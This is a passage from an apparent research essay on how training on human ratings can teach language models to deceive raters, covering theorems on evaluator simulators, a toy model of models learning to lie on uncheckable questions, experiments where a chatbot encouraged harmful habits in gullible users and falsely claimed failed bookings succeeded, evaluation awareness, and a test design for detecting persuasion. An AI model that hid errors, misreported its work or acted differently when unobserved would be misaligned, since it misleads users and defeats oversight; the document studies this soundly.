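The two failures cover all the ways in which this kind of training can go wrong, provided that the same events always produce the same log. Suppose that the policy with the best ratings is not truly the best, and that the truly best policy does not get the best ratings. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy with the best ratings must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is a simple identity:

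apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

If a policy has a lower true value than another but a higher apparent one, it must be overestimated more or underestimated less. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate this result as a minimum size for the evaluator's error, which must favour the worse policy by at least the difference in true value. In the CUDA example, the error favours hiding by 1.5, which is more than the 0.5 of true value that hiding loses. They also prove that deception stops being worthwhile in their model once its expected penalty exceeds what it gains from the evaluator's errors, which is why audits might help.

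Lang and colleagues checked their thresholds by training reward models on the choices of a simulated rater. The learned policy switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where the calculation predicted. This confirms the arithmetic for a task with a handful of possible outcomes, but it is weak evidence about human raters. The simulated rater weighs every possible history behind a log, and its level of suspicion is fixed. Real raters who discovered a few hidden failures would presumably become more suspicious, perhaps enough that hiding errors would no longer earn a higher reward. In the extreme case, a rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would value that behaviour correctly on average, even without seeing the log.

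Modelling what the rater can see helps only sometimes. When Lang and colleagues built the rater's exact beliefs into the training, the system found the best policy in three of four test cases. It failed on the hidden errors in the first CUDA case. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the system can't learn from the ratings how much the rater values each version separately.

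A limited view does not by itself make hiding errors worthwhile. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) analyses a setting in which an AI and a person pursue the same reward, but only the person knows exactly what that reward is. In this setting, revealing error messages can be part of the best solution. In the CUDA example, the agent has an incentive to hide errors because training rewards it for the rater's impression of the result.

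### Mistakes that a model can predict

Friedl and colleagues reach a more general conclusion by drawing the training set-up as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Four variables matter. Y is the truth about the question, D is the model's answer, E is the answer the evaluator believes to be right, and U is the reward. The important arrows are

Y → E, directly or through evidence

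D → U ← E, with U = 1 if D = E and U = 0 otherwise.

The model chooses D based on what it can observe, and no arrow runs directly from Y to U. In the earlier example of a model that judges code, Y is whether the code works and E is the engineer's verdict, which can differ from Y when the engineer misses a subtle bug.

Their Theorem 5.1 concerns evaluators who make *learnable mistakes* in training. A mistake is learnable if, given everything the model observes, its best prediction of the evaluator's answer differs from its best prediction of the truth. If training contains such mistakes, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluator simulator and is dishonest wherever the two predictions differ. The proof is short. The reward depends on matching E, so the answer with the highest expected reward is the one the evaluator will most probably believe.

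Random mistakes don't have this effect. Suppose the engineer mislabels one program in ten, with no pattern the model could detect. The truth is still the best prediction of each label, so an honest model earns 0.9 on average and no other policy can do better. Now suppose the engineer always misses one recognisable kind of timing bug but labels everything else correctly. A model that calls the programs with that bug correct earns 1 on each, while a model that reports the bug earns 0. On yes-or-no questions, a model can earn more than an honest one only if it can recognise a group of cases that the evaluator gets wrong more than half the time.

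Under Theorem 5.1, one recognisable weakness in the evaluator is enough to make the honest policy's reward fall below the maximum, even if the evaluator is reliable overall. The shortfall may be tiny if the weakness rarely matters. Like the sums for the 100 questions, the theorem identifies the policy with the highest reward, which training may not reach.

The theorem also assumes that the model's answer can't influence what the evaluator believes, so the diagram has no arrow from D to E. This excludes persuasion by argument, which is probably how many convincing falsehoods win approval. A model that can change the evaluator's mind has more ways to earn reward with a falsehood. It can also persuade the evaluator to accept an unwelcome truth, which would narrow the gap in approval between true answers and falsehoods. The theorem doesn't determine which effect would be larger.

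### Leaving the uncheckable questions out

A developer might respond by training only on questions that the evaluator gets right. In the made-up example, this drops the 30 uncheckable questions. The honest and conditional policies then both earn 0.95, while persuasion everywhere earns 0.50. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy doesn't break the tie, because training measures drift only on the answers it samples, and the two policies give the same answers to the remaining questions.

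Friedl and colleagues treat this situation in Theorem 5.2, where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in another situation. If the training method does not favour one agent over another that does equally well, it may produce an evaluator simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator believes. Like the two reporters for the vault, agents with these goals do equally well in training and differ only where the evaluator would be wrong.

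Together, the theorems imply that if the developer trains on programs with a bug that the engineer reliably misses, the reward favours repeating the engineer's mistake. If the developer leaves those programs out, the reward doesn't favour either answer. Hiring a better engineer solves the problem for that bug, but Theorem 5.2 still applies to any bugs the better engineer would miss.

Statisticians have long known how to reward forecasters for honesty. A *proper scoring rule* pays them the most, on average, when they state the probabilities they actually believe. But calculating the payment requires the true outcome, which the evaluator doesn't have when a question can't be checked. Friedl and colleagues add that scoring rules and auctions reward people for honesty at the time, whereas a deployed model typically gets no reward for an honest answer. Training therefore has to leave the model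 with a habit or goal that makes it honest without one.

Theorem 5.2 depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either one. Real training methods have *inductive biases*, which are tendencies to learn some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. These could favour honest agents or evaluator simulators. If developers knew that their method reliably favoured honest agents, the theorem would not apply to it.

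Some researchers hope that such a bias will lead a capable model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels to learn the task itself and not the supervisor's errors. This approach is called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that, without extra techniques, it treats the supervisor's feedback as if it came from someone who saw everything, as ordinary RLHF does, and then depends on inductive biases to steer the model towards the true objective. Theorem 5.2 is not evidence for or against this hope.

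Friedl and colleagues prove that no method that is indifferent in this sense, and that gives feedback only on a model's behaviour, is certain to produce an honest agent. The impossibility in their paper's title refers to this guarantee, so such a method could still produce an honest agent. The theorem does not cover methods that also use information from inside the model. It would hold whether training produced an evaluator simulator in one run in a million or in almost every run, so researchers have to study what models learn to find out which is closer to the truth.

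## Whether training teaches a model to tell what will be checked

Training does not always produce the policy that earns the most reward. In the made-up example with 100 questions, the conditional policy earns 0.92 on average and the honest one 0.845. To get the higher reward, an assistant has to learn to treat checkable and uncheckable questions differently. An assistant that starts out treating them alike may take a long time to learn this, or never learn it.

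To tell what will be checked, a model needs a cue it can read before it answers. The language of a contract works well, because the model can see it and because it reliably predicts what an English-only rater can verify. If a bilingual rater and an English-only rater shared the work, and nothing in the prompt revealed which of them would score the answer, the model could adapt only to the average of the two.

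The model must also sometimes answer uncheckable questions with persuasive falsehoods, since training can strengthen only the answers that a model samples. Clay and colleagues found with their line of film dialogue that a model may never learn a behaviour that starts out too rare.

Finally, training has to last long enough for the assistant to learn to treat the two kinds of question differently. When a rater rewards a true answer about an English contract, true answers may become more likely in general, including on Polish contracts. Training on English contracts would then make it harder for the assistant to learn to favor persuasion over truth on Polish ones.

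### A model with two numbers

A small calculation shows how these requirements interact. Suppose an assistant always chooses between the true answer and a persuasive falsehood, and two numbers determine how often it picks the falsehood:

log-odds on a checkable question = b

log-odds on an uncheckable question = b + w.

The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 10% corresponds to about −2.2 and a probability of 50% to 0. The number b is the assistant's general tendency to choose the falsehood, and w is how much the cue changes that tendency. If w is 0, the assistant ignores the cue.

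With the made-up approval rates used earlier, a falsehood loses 0.45 of reward on a checkable question and gains 0.25 on an uncheckable one. Let p be the rate of falsehoods on checkable questions and q the rate on uncheckable ones. If each training step moves b and w in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, then

change in b ∝ −0.7 × 0.45 × p(1 − p) + 0.3 × 0.25 × q(1 − q)

change in w ∝ 0.3 × 0.25 × q(1 − q).

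The factors p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) shrink towards zero when the assistant nearly always gives the same kind of answer, because training then has few alternatives to compare.

Without a cue, w stays at 0 and the two rates are always equal. The change in b is then −0.24 × p(1 − p), which is negative at every rate. The losses on the 70 checkable questions outweigh the gains on the other 30, so the assistant eventually stops giving false answers, even on questions where the rater prefers them.

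Suppose the assistant can read the cue but has not yet learned to use it, so w starts at 0 and both rates start at 10%. On the first step, b falls by 0.0216 and w rises by 0.0068, both multiplied by the step size. The log-odds on uncheckable questions fall by about 0.015 times the step size, because the assistant is unlearning persuasion in general faster than it is learning to make an exception for uncheckable questions. As falsehoods become rare on checkable questions, b falls more slowly while w keeps growing. The rate on uncheckable questions starts to rise once q(1 − q) is more than 2.1 times p(1 − p).

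The table shows the resulting path. One unit of training is the amount needed to reach the lowest rate of falsehoods on uncheckable questions.

| Training so far | Falsehoods on checkable questions | Falsehoods on uncheckable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| 2.3 | 1.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 90% |

A short training run can make honesty look as if it generalises, even when a longer run would teach the model to answer differently depending on whether it can be checked. One unit of training that rewards truth on checkable questions appears to halve the falsehoods on uncheckable ones, but four units of the same training make nine in ten of those answers false.

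The gap between the two rates gives an earlier warning than either rate alone. The rates start out equal, but after one unit, falsehoods are already more than twice as common on uncheckable questions as on checkable ones. To see this, the developer would have to audit some of the uncheckable answers. The checkable answers give little warning, because their rate of falsehoods never returns to its starting level.

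A cue that is harder to learn from makes the early phase longer and more misleading. If w changes half as fast as b, falsehoods on uncheckable questions fall to about 1% before rising again, and the low point takes more than eight times as long to reach. A lower starting rate also lengthens the early phase. If the assistant begins with falsehoods on 1% of questions, the rate falls to about 0.5%, and reaching that low point takes nearly nine times as long as when it begins at 10%. An assistant that never gives a persuasive falsehood stays honest, because training has no such falsehoods to reinforce.

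The calculation leaves out the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and this penalty could prevent the later rise. With the penalty, the best policy raises the log-odds of a falsehood on uncheckable questions by 0.25 / c, where c is the constant that divides the reward. If c = 1, the rate of falsehoods on these questions rises from 10% to only about 12%. If c = 0.1, it rises to about 58%.

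The calculation also assumes that one shared number, b, affects every answer. If the assistant had a separate habit for each kind of question, honesty learned on checkable questions would not carry over to uncheckable ones, and falsehoods on the uncheckable ones would increase from the first step. Real networks probably fall between these cases. They also choose among far more than two answers, learn from noisy samples, and may have learned to associate a cue with bluffing from the human text they were first trained on. The path in the table is a possibility to look for in real training runs, but its timings can't be used to predict when changes would occur in them.

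### Users who are easy to please

Subject and format are the easiest cues for a model to find. A request for a function that comes with unit tests looks very different from a request for comments on a business strategy, and a model that predicts text well must be able to distinguish the two. Greenblatt reports that Claude models oversold their work mainly on tasks that programs could not easily check. The models may have been using this cue, or they may have been worse at such tasks. Experiments in which researchers control both the cue and the reward are more informative.

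Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran such an experiment with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, as a chatbot in several roles. In one, it played a therapist to users who described problems such as gambling, smoking or theft. A language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, training made replies like those in the top sixteenth of conversations more likely and replies like those in the bottom sixteenth less likely.

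The researchers divided the users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful habit, while the others preferred sound advice. Each user had a short profile, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made independent decisions.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with the other 98%. Before training, it almost never encouraged such habits, but in the initial experiments, where every user was gameable, it started doing so within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues suggest their method is good at finding subtle changes to harmless replies that raise the rating. If so, this kind of training can gradually build up a behaviour that the starting model hardly ever produces in full.

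In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable, and the researchers changed the cue that identified them. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles described gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" made the model more careful at first. A cue for what will be checked therefore doesn't need any sensible connection to checking, as long as it predicts the reward.

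The model could also use much weaker cues. When the researchers removed the profiles and made the users' opening messages hard to tell apart, the model struggled if it could reply only once but had no trouble if it could reply twice. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to work out the type of user from the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. A model can thus learn to act on a cue even when it is wrong about a fifth of the time or more. As in the sums for the 100 questions, the number of mistakes worth making depends on how common each group is, and Williams and colleagues expect the percentages to change with the mix of users.

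Standard tests did not detect the targeted behaviour. After training in which 2% of users were gameable, the therapist model scored the same as the original model on public benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. These benchmarks don't include the kinds of user that the model had learned to exploit.

Another role shows how a model can adapt to a new check. The chatbot tried to book tickets or hotels for users, but the booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another AI model to filter out training conversations it judged harmful. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter had more trouble recognising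 this as manipulation.

These experiments show that a small model can discover and use a cue when the reward depends on it. They don't measure how often this happens in commercial training, because the researchers wrote the prompts that made some simulated users reward bad advice. In the therapy role, the cue identified users who liked harmful replies, not users who couldn't check facts. The two situations are similar for training purposes, since in both the same kind of answer earns more reward in some cases than in others.

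Training with paid raters also gives a model fewer cues about what will be checked. Williams and colleagues point out that a model trained this way usually has no information about the person who will score its answer, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share. The subject of the question is therefore a more likely cue than the rater's skill. A model trained directly on its users' thumbs-up ratings may have both cues.

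### Answers that vary with the user's education

A model that had learned to tell the truth mainly to people who could catch its mistakes might give worse answers to users who seemed less educated. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, looked for this effect in three models that are now old. They put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

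In the main comparison, all three models did worse on TruthfulQA when given a biography of a less educated user than when given none. But the biographies differed in more than education. One described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist who plays the violin, and another a man from a small Texas town who likes fishing and repairs old cars. So the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies that differed in level of education but had identical hobbies and very similar wording. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with these matched biographies.

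| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
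| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Only Claude 3 Opus clearly fit the expected pattern, and its largest drop was for the less educated user from Iran. GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama 3-8B did better on TruthfulQA with a biography than without one, and scored highest for the less educated Iranian user. On SciQ, it did much worse with any biography, including the more educated American's.

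Even Claude's results don't establish that it was telling people falsehoods because they couldn't check. The researchers counted a refusal as a failure to answer correctly, and in the main experiments Claude refused about 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with under 4% when there was no biography. Some of its replies imitated the user in exaggerated broken English, which suggests it was playing a character. Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose that raters with little expertise reward answers that confirm their beliefs, and models learn to give such answers to similar users. But they did not compare the models before and after RLHF, so they could not test this. *Study*, a February 2026 MIT News article, presents the findings as being about leading models, although the three models date from 2023 and 2024.

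Later work with other models found smaller or different effects. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3-70B that the user had one of 18 identities, such as a high-school education, a religion or an age group. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA differed by at most 3.8% between identities. Across this and two other models, factual accuracy varied most with education, out of the six identity categories tested. But variation was measured as the average distance from the mean, which does not show whether less educated users got worse answers.

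A user's identity can affect a model's answer even when the user doesn't state it. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, added a new question to the end of each of about 8,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. The questions covered topics such as medical symptoms, legal rights and climate change, and the right answer did not depend on who was asking. In some of these areas, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered more than half the questions differently for women and men, or for Black and white users.

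"Differently" here means a statistically detectable change in the probability of a yes, and in a sample of this size a detectable change can be small. The results are evidence that models pick up information about users from ordinary conversation and that this information affects factual answers. Because Kearney and colleagues measured consistency rather than correctness, they don't show that the models give worse answers to people who are less able to check.

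### Signs of being tested

A model may also detect signs that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This differs from knowing which answers someone can check, since a test may contain questions that nobody can mark reliably, and an ordinary user can check many answers. In training, the evaluator usually scores every answer, so the model can't use the fact that it is being scored to tell the 70 checkable questions from the other 30. But evaluation awareness affects how much people can learn from a test, because a model that recognises tests might be truthful only in them.

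Researchers often report how well a model distinguishes test prompts from ordinary use as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen prompt from ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best of the open models, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, and models with two billion parameters or fewer scored close to 0.5. People scored 0.819 in an earlier study.

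Training affected recognition more than size did. Within a family of models, versions trained to follow instructions scored 0.05 to 0.17 higher than those that weren't, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) likewise disputes an earlier claim that larger models are steadily better at recognising tests.

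Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, examined six open models and found that the smaller ones recognised tests by the format of the prompt, while the larger ones often reasoned about its content. If models use similar cues to judge whether an answer will be checked, making all prompts look alike may remove the cue for a small model but not for a large one.

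In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used the difference to classify new prompts. At the best layer of each network, this method separated real user conversations from questions in the MASK honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. The two sets of prompts also differ in subject and style, so part of what the method detected may have been format.

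For the two Olmo 3 models, the researchers could examine each stage of training. The distinction was already present after the first stage, in which the models only learned to predict text. It became clearer when the models learned from example answers, then stayed about the same through training on preferences and reasoning. These models therefore had a usable cue before preference training began.

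The open models in these studies are much weaker than the best commercial ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what a leading model can recognise. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned being tested.

### Noticing a cue without acting on it

A model can detect a cue without the cue affecting its answer. Predicting text requires a model to track many features of a prompt, and most of them have no effect on whether its answer is truthful. In the two-number model, such an assistant can detect the cue but has a w of 0.

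Some evidence supports this objection. Heidari and colleagues sampled three answers to each of 1,000 MASK questions, and an AI judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. How test-like a question looked inside the network was also only weakly correlated with whether the model mentioned being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most models it was no better than the correlation for a random direction in the network's activity. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary model for comparison and gave it a visible sign of whether anyone was monitoring it. The model did not act on this information in two of three settings.

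A signal that normally doesn't affect a model's output can still do so when it is artificially altered. When Heidari and colleagues artificially made a network's activity more test-like, its score for remarks about being tested rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. They didn't measure truthfulness, so their experiment doesn't show whether recognising a test makes a model more honest.

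Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that a cue, in this case the user's stated identity, can affect a model's answers without affecting its knowledge. They trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using Llama's internal activity. The classifier was right 86–87% of the time whichever identity the user stated, while the accuracy of Llama's answers varied more. The differences were small, and the experiment doesn't show that the model was trying to please anyone.

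Whether a model acts on a cue also depends on its training, so a model that ignores a cue today may use it after more training. A user's favourite colour presumably had little effect on the model's advice until Williams and colleagues made the colour predict the ratings. A test showing that a model ignores a cue is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if raters later rewarded persuasive falsehoods wherever the cue appeared.

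Researchers can test whether a model is using a cue by changing only that cue. Williams and colleagues did this with the model they had trained on 2% gameable users, giving it two messages from the same user that differed only in the listed character traits. The model gave appropriate advice when the traits described the user as independent, but encouraged the harmful habit when they described the user as gullible. Ignorance of the habit's dangers can't explain the difference, because the model had the same knowledge in both conversations.

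## Designing a test that separates persuasion from honest error

An assistant that makes most of its mistakes on questions whose answers nobody can check may be telling people what they want to hear, or it may be trying to answer honestly and failing because those questions are harder. The wrong answers can look identical in both cases, so the test has to be designed to distinguish the two explanations.

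### Why comparing easy questions with hard ones fails

A higher error rate on questions that raters can't check than on questions they can doesn't by itself show that a model is persuading rather than making honest mistakes, because questions that are hard to check are usually also harder to answer, and the model usually knows less about them. A legal question that would take a rater days to verify probably also takes many steps to answer and rarely comes up in the model's training data.

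*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a reading test that shows how large the resulting gap can be. People answered multiple-choice questions about stories and articles several thousand words long. Some had unlimited time, while others had 45 seconds per question, enough only to skim or search for a phrase. A question counted as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong.

The best reading model of the time answered 55.4% of all the questions correctly but only 46.7% of the hard half, which implies about 64% on the easy half. The model only picked options from a list, and nobody had rewarded it for convincing anyone. A plain comparison of the two halves would still make it look 17 points less truthful where a hurried reader can't check its answers.

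### Six steps

A better test takes six steps:

1. Choose items with a reliable answer key that the evaluator does not have.
2. Run timed trials with evaluators to measure which items they can judge.
3. Establish that the model knows the right answer to each item.
4. Hold each item fixed and vary only the checkability cue.
5. See whether the wrong answers lean towards what evaluators favour or scatter.
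6. Compare the results with those of the same model before training.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is a partial example of a test that separates persuasion from honest error. It used raters who worked under a time limit and could not see the answer key, and it compared results before and after training.

### Choosing the items

The answer key can come from people with more time than the evaluator. Pang and colleagues took a majority vote among each question's writer and three to five readers who had no time limit, and dropped questions that most of those readers found ambiguous. When new readers tried a sample of the questions, their majority answer matched the key on 97.0% of the easy ones and 89.1% of the hard ones. Some of those mismatches may be errors in the key, which would unfairly lower an honest model's score, especially on the hard questions.

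In the timed trials, raters should judge answers like the model's own, with the time and tools they would have in training. For each item, the researcher can show some raters the right answer and others a convincing wrong one, and then calculate

checkability = share who approve the right answer − share who approve the wrong one.

A score of 1 means raters can always tell true answers from false ones, and a score of 0 means they can't tell at all. In the made-up example with 100 questions, the score is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 on the checkable questions and 0.60 − 0.85 = −0.25 on the uncheckable ones. The uncheckable group should contain only items with negative scores, since a score of 0 gives the model no reason to prefer a falsehood.

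A few raters aren't enough to score a single item reliably. If five raters see each version and all of them are guessing, the item's score will still be at least 0.4 away from zero about a third of the time. Researchers can avoid being misled by this by sorting items with one set of raters and remeasuring the groups with another.

The third step rules out ignorance as the explanation for a false answer. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts added two indirect questions. If the answers conflicted, they recorded the model as having no belief. Otherwise they treated the consistent answer as the model's belief and compared it with what the model said under pressure, to measure honesty, and with the truth, to measure accuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be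 more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A researcher testing the effect of checkability would keep only the items on which the model's belief matches the answer key.

This filter can discard the items on which a model is dishonest, because an evaluator simulator gives the approved answer even to a neutral question and so appears not to know the correct one. One remedy is to set a task in which a false belief would cause a visible error. In the supply contract example, the researcher could ask the assistant to calculate what the supplier may charge in August and have a program check the result. An assistant that applies the Polish price clause correctly in the calculation, but tells the rater that prices are fixed, knew about the clause.

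*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a problem that this remedy doesn't solve. Suppose training has taught a model to give a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. The model may know that the answer is false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Evidence of what the model believes when the trigger is absent isn't enough to tell these two cases apart.

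Asking the model about its motives helps little. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models whether they had deliberately underperformed on tests. Llama-3.3-70B gave false confessions on 3 of 11 questions and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 6 of 11. Greenblatt once challenged Claude Opus 4.5 about its reasons for stopping early, and it replied that it had been looking for an excuse. He doubts that this reply is better evidence than another AI's opinion of the same transcript.

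### Changing only the cue

The researcher then gives the model each item in two versions that differ only in what they imply about checking. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) did this with AI agents in a debate, keeping the topic, model and settings the same and changing only an opening notice. One version told the agents that people were monitoring them, and another that their responses were "absolutely NOT being observed". Few real users write like that, so the notice itself may have suggested a test.

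A plainer pair of prompts would be "your rater has the answer key" and "your rater does not have the answer key". Both imply that someone will score the answer and that a right answer exists. A prompt that says no key exists might suggest that the question has no settled answer, and an honest model could reasonably change its answer for that reason. A third version with an irrelevant sentence, such as the name of the batch the question came from, would show how much any change of wording affects the answers.

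Such an experiment can show that an effect is small or absent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) put hints into questions and recorded how often models mentioned them when explaining their answers. The rate was 20.7% by default and 21.8% when models were told that someone was observing their reasoning, with about 1,900 trials in each condition. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to +3.7 points, so the effect was small at most. But someone can watch a model without being able to check its answers, so this result doesn't show whether models behave differently when their answers can't be checked.

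A positive result doesn't show the model's motive. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues gave one model traits that favour scheming and trained another for comparison. In the only setting where the comparison model acted on signs of monitoring, it initially responded more strongly than the first model. An AI judge that read the comparison model's reasoning concluded that it was mostly following company policy.

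### Which way the errors lean

If a model is trying to persuade, its extra errors should fall on the wrong answers that raters like best. The researcher therefore has to identify these answers in advance. Pang and colleagues, for instance, asked their untimed readers to name the most tempting wrong option for each question.

*Check My Work?* (2025) varied which answer the person asking appeared to favour by having a simulated student mention either the right answer or a wrong one to the same question. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, gained 14.7 points of accuracy when the student was right and lost 15 when the student was wrong. Its errors clearly leaned towards the student's view. Part of that tendency could still be honest, since a student's answer is some evidence about the truth.

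Repeated sampling shows whether errors scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, collected at least 30 answers to most of their questions and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one answer to the next, and variance is the part that changes. As the models reasoned for longer, variance made up a larger share of their error. This suggests that honest mistakes on long, difficult work will often differ from one answer to the next.

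How closely an assistant's errors match raters' preferences tells a researcher more than how closely the errors match each other. An assistant that misunderstands a Polish clause may misread it the same way every time, while one optimizing for approval may invent a different convincing story each time.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles that list who can contact whom and ask whether a message could get from one person to another. One score measures whether a model's errors favour one kind of answer. The other, a measure of knowledge, is how often the model gets the full puzzle wrong but a simpler part right. Wu and colleagues treat high values on both scores as strong evidence of deception, but accept that neither alone establishes it.

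For most of the 16 models tested, both scores rose as the puzzles got harder. An honest shortcut could produce the same pattern. A model that assumes long chains of contacts are unbroken would err in one direction and still handle the short chains correctly. The experiment had no rater and no cue about whether an answer could be checked, so it can't show whether the direction of the errors is related to approval.

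### Comparing the model with its earlier self

Let U be the error rate on uncheckable items and C the error rate on checkable ones. The effect of training on the gap between them is

D = (U after − U before) − (C after − C before).

Suppose errors on uncheckable items go from 20% to 22% during training while errors on checkable items fall from 10% to 5%. Then D is 2 − (−5), or 7 percentage points. The subtraction removes whatever made the uncheckable items harder at the start, assuming training would otherwise have changed both error rates equally.

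That assumption is doubtful, because raters can correct a model's mistakes only where they notice them. Most of the 7 points here come from improvement on the checkable items, where an honest model would improve too. D would still be 5 points if errors on the uncheckable items had stayed at 20%. In the earlier calculation with two numbers, D reaches 2.6 points even though falsehoods become rarer on both kinds of question. A positive D therefore shows that training widened the gap, but not that the model learned to persuade.

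The same subtraction works better on the two versions of each item from the fourth step. In both versions, the model can use whatever raters taught it about the item, so uneven correction can't explain why the gap between the versions grew. Training may instead have made the model less careful when the rater has no answer key, or better at noticing tests.

### An illustration with 400 items

Suppose that 400 items pass the first three steps. A model answers each of them twice, once after reading that an answer key exists and once after reading that there is none. It gets 12% wrong with a key and 19% wrong without one. These numbers are invented, as are all the others in this example. The standard error of the 7-point gap is

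√[(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.19 × 0.81) / 400] ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 12 points, and a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time if the cue made no difference.

This formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although they concern the same items. A paired analysis counts only the items whose result changed. If 36 of the 48 items that the model got wrong with a key were also wrong without one, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points.

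The gap can't come from harder questions, missing knowledge or mistakes in the answer key, because these are the same in both versions. A model that was honest and equally careful in both wouldn't produce it, and neither would one whose habits depended only on the subject. Several explanations remain, and each predicts a further result that the researcher can look for.

| Surviving explanation | What else it predicts |
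|---|---|
| The model chooses persuasive answers when nobody has a key | The extra errors fall mainly on the wrong answers that raters favour |
| The model makes less effort when nobody has a key | Its reasoning gets shorter, and errors also rise on items that raters can check without a key |
| The model suspects a test in one version | The gap changes when the prompts look more like ordinary use |
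| The model takes "no answer key" to mean that the question is open | The gap disappears if both prompts mention a key and only the rater's access to it differs |

To test for lower effort, the researcher can add Sudoku puzzles. A rater can catch a wrong solution without an answer key, so a model that gives false answers only where they are unlikely to be caught shouldn't give more of them here. A model that is making less effort will make more mistakes on these puzzles too. Lower effort can do as much harm as persuasion if the model sounds equally confident in both versions of the test.

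A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to deal with, because it could bias the result in either direction. The model might take more care when an answer key is mentioned because it suspects an exam, which would create a gap, or when there is no key because it suspects a trap, which would hide one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting findings. In one experiment, changing how strongly models registered a test changed their behaviour, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

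Four hundred items are too few for the other comparisons. Suppose raters' favourite wrong answer accounts for 16 of the 48 errors with a key and 38 of the 76 without one. Its share rises from 33% to 50%, which looks like persuasion, but the standard error of that difference is about 9 points because only the wrong answers count. The comparison with the model before training is similarly imprecise. If the earlier model got 12% wrong with a key and 13% without one, training widened the gap by 6 points, with a standard error of about 3.5. Halving that standard error would take 1,600 items.

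### Two scorers for one task

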